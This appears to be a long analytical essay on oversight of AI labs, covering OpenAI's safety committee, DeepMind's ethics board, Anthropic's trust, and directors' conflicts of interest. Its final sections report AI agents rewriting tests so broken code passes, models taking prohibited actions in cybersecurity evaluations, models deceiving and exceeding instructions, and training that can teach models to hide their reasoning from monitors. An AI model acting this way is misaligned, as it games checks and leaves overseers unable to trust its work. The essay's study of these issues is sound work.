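In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

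The cancellation is the kind of outcome that people who want safety seats hope for, but it is much less clear that a safety seat produced it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for what he called a "seemingly unilateral decision", but argued that no private company should be the one to decide. OpenAI presented the cancellation as its own choice, and no order from the committee is publicly known. Christiano had joined the same month, but nothing public connects him to the decision.

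The committee may have pressed for all of this in private. Managers may also have cancelled the model because they expected the committee to block it, in which case the veto worked without anyone using it. Or they may have had enough reasons of their own to cancel it, since a second break-in so soon after the first would have been a disaster for the company. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

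Showing that the committee can make OpenAI's managers hold back a model would require a case in which Altman wanted to release one and the committee refused. Three years after the dismissal, no such case is public. The evidence so far supports only the claim that managers can hold back a model when they see the danger themselves.

### The ethics board at DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had asked Google to promise an ethics board to oversee their technology and a ban on military uses. Jaan Tallinn's seat on DeepMind's board gave him little power once Google owned the company, so anyone who shared his worries had to rely on those promises.

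In 2019, *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement would give DeepMind's ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence the company built. Few safety bodies have had a stronger right. But Google never published the names of the board's members, and there is little public record of its work. According to the biographer Walter Isaacson, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk came away thinking it was worthless. He co-founded OpenAI that December.

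DeepMind's leaders spent the next few years trying to get a separate legal structure for their research. One idea was to borrow a form nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI that powerful. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks and that senior Google executives would make up most of the body reviewing the ethics of DeepMind's work.

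By then, the founders had very little to bargain with. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. No other shareholder could take the founders' side. They could have resigned, but the technology, the computers and the staff contracts would have stayed with Google.

The promise about military use also weakened. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, according to *Time*. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

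DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before the sale, when Google wanted the company and they could still refuse. A promise that took effect immediately, such as a named board with its own budget and published rules, would have been more useful to them than a right over a technology that did not exist yet. After the sale, Google could let the ethics board lapse without publicly breaking any promise.

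### What Anthropic's trust can do

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic describes its arrangements as "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove directors, which OpenAI's safety committee cannot. The trust's Class T share carries no vote on other shareholder matters and no financial rights.

The trustees cannot themselves order Anthropic to delay a model. They would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them with people who agreed. Those directors could then instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. Each step takes time, and a release may be only days away.

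It is also unclear whether a release decision would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus leaving such decisions to the directors. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members when the company filed its prospectus were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the trust.

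An Anthropic employee has written that the trustees receive the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and that the company consults them about changes to its safety policy. This gives them a chance to object early, provided the reports are complete.

### Empty seats

The trust has been slow to use even its clearest power. Its appointees gained a board majority when Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, but lost it when Jay Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to loops.

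That left six directors. The trust had chosen three, and the others were Dario Amodei, who was the chief executive, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If the board split evenly, the chief executive had the deciding vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For at least four months, Dario Amodei and the other two could therefore have won any ordinary vote against all three of the trust's directors by voting together. He presumably would have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own job, but a tie would still have left him in place.

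The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat. They may have been looking for a good candidate and seen no urgent dispute coming. But nobody can know when a decisive vote will come, and the 2023 crisis at OpenAI also depended on vacancies.

Two of the trust's five seats were empty until October 2026, when it added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. He joined Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the remaining seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

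Cuéllar's move raises concern about trustees' independence. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, but one who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. There is no sign that this affected anything Cuéllar did. A waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company would remove this concern.

None of the four trustees in October 2026 made their name in technical AI safety. Christiano did, and he was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its members may be very good at spotting a dishonest executive or a reckless business plan, but they would depend more on others to tell them whether a model's test results were alarming.

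### Who can overrule the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers defended the shareholders' power to amend the trust without the trustees' consent as "a kind of failsafe" to protect shareholders. The majority required to amend it was to rise over time, as the company's technology became more powerful and a firm commitment mattered more.

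*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that if shareholders can overrule, change or abolish the trust, it can do only what they will tolerate. The critic did not claim to know that the trust was powerless, but complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. The missing details included the size of the majority shareholders would need to overrule the trust and how the rules would treat a dispute. The critic also worried that the company and some long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, because outsiders could not tell what that meant in practice.

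Secrecy remained a problem for three years. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a report from *The Wall Street Journal*, noted that the company had still not disclosed the terms governing the trust. Working from the company's public charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trustees and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished agreement.

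Anthropic's defence is that people expect the wrong thing of the trust. The employee who described the trustees' access to safety reports called the trust a backstop against the company drifting towards its shareholders' interests over the years, not a second management team. The trust's designers called it "a kind of modest experiment". A failsafe is also easy to defend in principle, because five people who choose their own successors could make a terrible mistake or come under the influence of a hostile group, and somebody should be able to correct that.

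This reply answers the charge that the trust should run the company, but it is weaker against the critic's main point. The trust has appointed well-regarded directors, but there is no known case in which it appointed or removed one against the founders' wishes. Until that happens, nobody can tell whether the trust would be an effective backstop if it and the founders disagreed.

### What the stock market listing changed

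The listing in November 2026 let the founders use their Class F share to choose who fills every seat the trust doesn't control. Outside investors therefore lost Razavi's seat, the only one they had been able to fill.

The founders need that special share to stay in control. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, Popular AI reports, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, which leaves the decision to ordinary investors. Agreement among four of the seven founders is therefore enough to decide a general shareholder vote.

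Employees other than the founders also got new Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. The shares give employees a check on the trust, because the board can put some of the trust's appointments to an employee vote.

If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, Anthropic's rules allow something like the OpenAI revolt. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board, while Anthropic's staff could join the founders in a vote. That would be less destructive, because the company would survive the dispute, and easier, because employees risk much less by voting than by resigning. The trust is safest when staff believe its directors are right, and Anthropic's staff had most of the relevant expertise to begin with. But they also own shares, and a long delay could reduce the value of those shares.

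Other changes make the company harder for outsiders to influence. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be fully independent. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. A hostile buyer would then need more than one election to replace the shareholder-elected directors.

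The listing did make one right much easier to use. Shareholders can now sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit if they own $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each. Without the listing, they would have needed 2% of Anthropic, worth $30 billion at the listing price. Tallinn could afford the new minimum thousands of times over, and a small campaign group with a few rich supporters could afford it too.

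Investors who sued Anthropic for neglecting safety would probably lose, because courts accept almost any informed and honest decision by directors. A lawsuit could still force the company to hand over documents showing how its directors had weighed a risk. However, investors who think Anthropic worries about safety too much can also sue, and there are many more of them.

### Who can remove the overseers

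Each of these bodies had, or has, a real legal power. They differ in how others can get round it.

| | Main power | Who can remove or overrule the overseers | Who can defeat them by leaving or withholding money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismissing the chief executive | Only a majority of the directors | Staff, with Microsoft's help |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Halting a release | Normally the rest of the Foundation's board, under the attorneys general's supervision | Staff, investors and suppliers |
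| DeepMind's ethics board | Control of any artificial general intelligence | Google, in practice | Google, which paid for everything |
| Anthropic's trust | Electing four of seven directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Founders, staff, investors and suppliers |

The OpenAI directors of 2023 had the best protection against removal and still lost. Legal protection is worth having, but it matters less than how many people a decision would drive away and how easily they could work elsewhere. Leading researchers in 2026 can choose between several rich labs, so staff can leave even more easily than they could in 2023.

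OpenAI's committee improves on the old board mainly because it can make a smaller decision, such as delaying one model by two months. Nobody would have to choose between Altman and the directors over such a delay, and employees may be annoyed, but few would resign. The committee's members also have the support of two state governments, which could object if the Foundation suddenly replaced Kolter or Christiano after an unwelcome decision.

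Anthropic's founders would lose their special voting share if they walked out and too few of them remained. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge after that. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, Altman gave up no votes by leaving. Anthropic's rule offers some protection, but the trustees would inherit a badly damaged company if most of the researchers had left with the founders.

Companies that supply money or computers can apply pressure without hiring anyone. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from documents filed with the prospectus, that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, but a director considering a long delay would have to ask whether it might put that money at risk. Interest on the $42 billion of notes that pay for Anthropic's chips also adds to the company's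 debt, by about $3.8 billion in the first year if Anthropic uses all the notes.

For this reason, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. This is a good test because a pause in a year of record growth would prove much less. Anthropic has not publicly faced such a test.

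### Who learns of a problem in time

A body that can halt a release has to hear of the danger, agree to act, and make its decision hold. The chance that it changes a dangerous decision is roughly

q = chance of hearing in time × chance of voting to act × chance that the decision holds

If each is one half, q is 1 in 8. If the members hear of only one serious problem in ten, q falls to 1 in 40. Better legal protection could then at most double q, to 1 in 20, by making every decision hold. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a stronger veto may be the wrong thing to ask for.

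In 2021, Google's executives took over most of the review of DeepMind's work, and in 2023, OpenAI's directors doubted what their chief executive told them. In July 2026, the danger arose during a test that few people were watching. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that other AI companies later disclosed worrying incidents too, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI's committee. All these overseers relied on managers to tell them what was going wrong, and managers may not know or may prefer not to say.

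Someone offered a place on such a body could ask for a few permanent technical staff who work only for it. They could read monitoring records from internal tests long before a release committee would otherwise see anything. The body could also ask that the company's safety researchers be free to report to it directly. This works only if researchers are willing to do so, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Christiano hears what the company's directors hear, which is a good start, but directors may not be told everything. OpenAI's directors did not know about ChatGPT until it was public.

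## Does the role compromise the person who holds it?

Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit without giving the lab any money, so his seat can't speed up the lab the way a grant can. The seat can still make him less independent, because directors and advisers learn secrets they have to keep and may need the goodwill of the people they are supposed to check.

A partial loss of independence can remove the case for taking a board seat. In the earlier worked example, a funder on the board had a 1 in 20 chance of changing the decisive choice, and needed at least a 1 in 30 chance to justify money that was 90% replaceable. If the role leads the funder to drop a third of the objections that would have succeeded, the chance falls to 1 in 30 and the net benefit disappears.

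### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed several close relationships when it published its reasons for the 2017 grant. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when deciding which labs to get close to. It also thought that existing friendships between people at the two organisations would make communication easier. OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication.

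These ties made it harder to judge the grant's results. After three years, Open Philanthropy was to decide whether OpenAI was a good influence, even though its own director's housemates had worked there. Someone with no connection to the household could have done that review. The ties do not show that the grant was a mistake. Few people worried about AI in 2017 and many of them knew each other, so a funder with no friends at OpenAI would probably have understood it less well.

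Open Philanthropy later lost its representative on OpenAI's board because of the same relationships, when Karnofsky left over his wife's role at Anthropic. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates his resignation to the autumn of 2021. Anthropic had raised its first funding round by then, so for some months one of OpenAI's directors was married to a founder of a competitor.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, partly to remove any doubt about his role in its grants. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank, later became an Anthropic trustee and then one of its executives. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky*.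 Nothing suggests that either man acted improperly, but so few people fill these roles that many end up overseeing friends or future employers.

Avoiding conflicts of interest can also deprive a lab of good overseers. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, left Anthropic's trust in December 2023 to prevent any conflict with RAND's policy work. Christiano left the trust the following April for his government job. Luke Muehlhauser left the company's board in May because, he said, the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. One critic could not see why supporting strong regulation should keep anyone off the board of a company that claimed to want regulation. In six months, Anthropic lost three overseers who knew a great deal about AI risk or policy, and conscientious people may be the most likely to leave for such reasons.

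### What a director may not say

Directors usually have to keep board business secret, so outsiders can't tell from their public statements whether they are still trying to influence the lab or have given up. Karnofsky and Zico Kolter may both have achieved a good deal that they can't disclose.

Secrecy can also prevent people from saying things they could have said as outsiders. Suppose an independent researcher suspects that a lab is about to train a model whose reasoning nobody can read. The researcher can publish that suspicion. If the researcher joins the board and learns that the suspicion is correct, repeating it in public may break a confidence, so the public can lose a critic when the lab gains a well-informed director.

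Outside evaluators face a similar problem. METR, which tests AI models and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted to a few of its staff (METR, 2026). The system covers information about its funding and its relationships with labs, so outsiders may lack some of the facts they need to judge its independence. Labs would probably share much less with METR if it could not keep secrets.

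A new director could ask for a narrow exception before joining. For example, the lab could agree to let directors reveal that they voted against a release, but not the technical reasons. The public would learn of a serious dispute, and the lab could still protect its trade secrets.

### Money that depends on Anthropic

A safety group may depend on a lab's success without taking money from it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one example, because its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that it has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014, and that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks it might "grow a lot". Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with Class N shares. According to one widely read estimate, the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy.

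Suppose a safety group spends $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from people whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares. The group campaigns for a pause in AI development and wins. If the share price halves and those donors halve their giving, the group loses 30% of its budget. A donor who invested as a hedge may accept that loss, because the danger has fallen too. The group's staff, who could lose their jobs, might find it harder to accept. This could affect which campaigns they choose, even if no donor threatens them.

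*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement, which supplies much of the money for AI safety, has grown too close to AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a narrower case about a group of twelve organisations that want to place evaluators inside AI companies. It traces how billionaires who invest in the companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme at a charitable funder.

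The test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many people would, just as they would distrust a pollution monitor funded by a charity whose money came from oil.

Bak-Coleman maps the connections but does not identify a finding that any evaluator softened. METR refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, and it published a detailed and embarrassing account of how OpenAI's agents behaved. But that rule does not by itself exclude donations from an investor's charity. METR also uses model access that AI companies provide for its research, though it promises to disclose conflicts it cannot remove. Bak-Coleman is partly concerned with whether the public will trust these evaluators, and good conduct does little to earn that trust if outsiders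 cannot see it.

People with shares often believe that the money does not affect them. One Anthropic employee wrote that they had argued inside the company for commercially costly steps and had hardly thought about their own shares while doing so. A reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to be sceptical, but thought other pressures were much stronger, including having a secure, high-status job and not wanting to hurt colleagues' feelings. If so, a director who refuses shares avoids the most visible conflict but may still face larger ones.

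### Why OpenAI's dismissals matter to its directors

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

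On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted within the company's norms, and that internal rules for the investigation were still being developed while it was under way. Each also gave an account of the reason for their dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
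- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. By the letter's account, board members and senior executives knew about this work.

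All three denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI gave a very different account. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not make the details public.

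Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good legal reasons to say little about former staff, and someone can do valuable safety work and still mishandle confidential material. But the effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on whether they know what is allowed. The researchers wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access.

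The three were employees, not directors. Altman cannot simply dismiss a member of the Foundation's board, so the case does not show that Christiano would lose his seat for speaking out. The less direct danger is that he has to learn about problems from people whom OpenAI can dismiss. If they become more careful about what they tell him, his independence will be of little use. Contact with board members evidently did not protect Balesni from dismissal.

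Directors can also fear losing informal access. Executives may have to send a director the board papers, but they can choose whether to mention an early plan in conversation. A director who publicly criticises them may stop hearing about plans while they are still easy to change.

### People who kept criticising

Some people have kept speaking out even though they could lose money or a seat. Tallinn backed the 2023 call for a pause while he owned Anthropic shares, and was still calling for a halt in December 2026. Even if those shares made up only half of his roughly $17 billion fortune, a halt that cut their price by 50% would cost him more than $4 billion.

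Tallinn is strong evidence that someone with a financial stake in a lab can still speak out about it. But he has no board seat at Anthropic, does not work there, and would still be extremely rich if he lost his stake. A researcher whose savings are all in one company is in a weaker position to speak out.

Christiano published his concerns on the day he announced his new role. In a footnote, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. They imply that the annual risk rises, since if no such loss occurs in the first year, the risk over the following two is about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year. Two months later, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the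 next three years".

The board seat has not stopped Christiano from warning people about AI. But these warnings concern the whole industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist had recently written about the dangers of AI that rapidly improves itself. A harder test would come if he thought OpenAI had made a dangerous decision and had to choose whether to say so while still on the board.

Helen Toner came closer to that test. In October 2023, while she was an OpenAI director, she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. They criticised OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which they thought had encouraged rivals to rush, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her that the paper could harm OpenAI while American regulators were investigating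 the company. By Toner's account, he then tried to get her off the board.

Despite the paper, Toner would probably have kept her seat for longer if she had not voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks later. But a fairly mild criticism in an academic paper was enough to start a struggle over her place on the board. Later directors know this, and some may save their public criticism for something more important.

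### Does disclosure help?

Karnofsky has been open about his conflict of interest. In 2024, a reader suggested that, because of his wife's shares, he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that she did not currently plan to sell them all, partly because they carried important votes, and that even if she sold them, he could not claim to be impartial about a company she led. He added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he supported would mostly reduce the shares' value. He wrote that readers would have to decide how to weigh his conflict.

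Research in other fields suggests that a financial stake can bias people's advice, even when they disclose it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar more closely, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 if they did.

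Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the conflict was disclosed. The guessers became more suspicious, but not enough to correct for the exaggeration. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less than when the conflict was secret. Readers of a published article have more time than these students and can compare it with other people's work. An adviser who cares about a long-term reputation also has more reason to be honest than a stranger in an experiment. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

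In medicine, studies tend to favour their funders even when researchers follow accepted methods. Bak-Coleman cites a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), which compiled papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were about 27% more likely to report that a product worked and about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Companies may choose comparisons that make their products look good, or fund trials that were already likely to succeed. An evaluator funded by an investor's charity is further from the company than these researchers were, so the effect may be smaller, but nobody has measured it for AI.

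Disclosure seems to work better when people can still avoid the conflict. In three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it if they had to disclose it. Someone considering a seat can still avoid the conflict if they haven't accepted any shares.

### What to settle before accepting a seat

Refusing shares is the easiest safeguard for a director or adviser who has another income. Christiano holds none in OpenAI, and Anthropic's trustees may have no financial interest in the company. Getting rid of shares later is harder. Beth Barnes of METR, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but the company offered only occasional chances to sell and would not let her donate them. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of their value.

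The question is harder for employees, because shares make up much of their pay. A researcher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025 decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to donate and partly for financial security. Labs could instead pay safety staff the same total amount in cash. Staff would still have a salary to protect, but they would not risk losing much of their wealth if a model were delayed. If safety staff were paid less than everyone else, more of the best researchers might choose to work on capabilities. A participant in a discussion of this issue thought owning shares could help safety staff inside a company, because colleagues may listen more to someone who would lose money alongside them.

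Giving up money can also make a warning more credible. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety two months before he would have received his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, which answers a common suspicion that people in AI exaggerate its dangers to make their companies look important.

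A new director can publish their concerns before joining, as Christiano did, which gives outsiders a record to compare with later statements. This works best if the concerns are specific. If a director had called for outside testing before every release, anyone would notice if they said nothing when a release went ahead without it. It would be harder to tell whether a director had softened their position on "AI risk" in general.

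It also helps to write down, while leaving is still easy, the conditions for resigning. The Anthropic employee who keeps such a list included a serious breach of the company's safety policy and a loss of trust in its leaders' integrity. They also promised themselves not to count their pay or planned donations as a reason to stay. They have published only some of the conditions, and several depend on their own judgement. Christiano's public statement contains no conditions for resigning.

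Conditions for resigning are more useful if other people can check them. A director on OpenAI's safety committee could promise to resign if the company released a model after the committee had voted to hold it back, or if managers repeatedly refused to let committee members speak privately with safety staff. Someone outside the lab could keep a copy of the conditions and remind the director when one is met. If the only condition is a loss of trust in the lab's leaders, the director will have worked with them for years, and perhaps become their friend, before having to decide whether it has been met.

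## Do labs with safety-minded backers behave differently?

Even a director who stays independent for years achieves little if the lab ends up behaving like labs that never had such a director. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had early funders or directors who worried about AI, while Meta and xAI had few. If safety-minded backers make a lasting difference, the two groups should behave differently today.

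xAI fits its group awkwardly. Musk had helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared AI, and he signed the 2023 call for a pause. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised xAI from its launch that year. So xAI had a worried founder and a worried adviser, though nobody like Tallinn or Open Philanthropy among its main backers.

### Two ways to compare the labs

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, test results and companies' answers to a survey. An A is 4 points and an F is 0. The evidence only runs to 3 June 2026, so their grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face.

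The Index mostly measures how a company manages risk. Its scores do not certify that any particular model is safe to use (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. For example, an agent asked to repair a program cheats if it rewrites the tests so the broken program passes. The table combines Gray Swan's results with Index scores from eWeek and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

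| Company | Place in the Index | Index score | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 2.66 (C+) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2.28 (C) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 2.01 (C) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | 4th | – | – |
| xAI | 7th | 0.65 (F) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The three labs with safety-minded backers took the top three places in the Index, and their best models cheated far less than xAI's. But Google's two models, which come from the same company with the same history, differ from each other more than Grok 4.7 differs from GPT-6.2 Astra. How a company trains a particular model evidently matters a great deal.

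The Index also has a conflict of interest. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and owns a large stake in Anthropic, the top-ranked company. Outside experts graded every company harshly, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely. A milder bias is possible because the Index rewards practices that people like Tallinn have long asked for, such as publishing a safety policy.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also studied cheating. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and flagged any step that broke an explicit rule or went beyond the task. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats the results as minimum rates. According to The Decoder, every leading model the institute tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then took them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos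 Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

A low rate of cheating may also be weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

### Backers and founders choose each other

Investors who fund only careful founders will end up with careful companies, even if they have no influence on how those companies behave. Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei because he already knew that Amodei cared about safety, so Anthropic might have ranked first in the Index with different investors.

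Watching one lab as its backers come and go would be more informative. OpenAI lost all its safety-minded directors after the crisis of November 2023. In 2026, it still ranked second in the Index, the reviewers thought it was the best at assessing risks, and its newest model cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. The departed directors may have left staff and habits that lasted. It is just as possible that OpenAI's conduct never depended much on the directors, and that lawsuits, attorneys general and an embarrassing break-in now give it other reasons to be careful.

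Rankings can also change quickly. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) described, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Nobody has linked either move to a change of investors. Meta had published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests that legal requirements contributed to its rise.

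The labs barely differ in existential safety, the area early backers cared about most. This area covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity, and no company scored above a C− in it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their AI, and all four gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. Having safety-minded backers made no visible difference to where the companies ended up on military use.

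### Why METR thought Anthropic's models were low-risk

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Anthropic thought that the models probably could not do much harmful work unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it was wrong.

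In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

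Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If the risk was low because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, they were safe in July 2026 for much the same reason that a weak model from a careless lab is safe. The review therefore gives little support to the idea that Anthropic's culture or funders made its models safe, and its reassurance will stop applying as the models become more capable.

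Anthropic's report also disclosed several lapses, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic graded models during training in a way that put pressure on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Safety-minded backers want this kind of openness, and Anthropic deserves credit for it, but the lapses happened at the lab with the best grade in the Index.

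### What other labs copied from Anthropic

A lab can also affect safety by changing how its rivals behave. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He said this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

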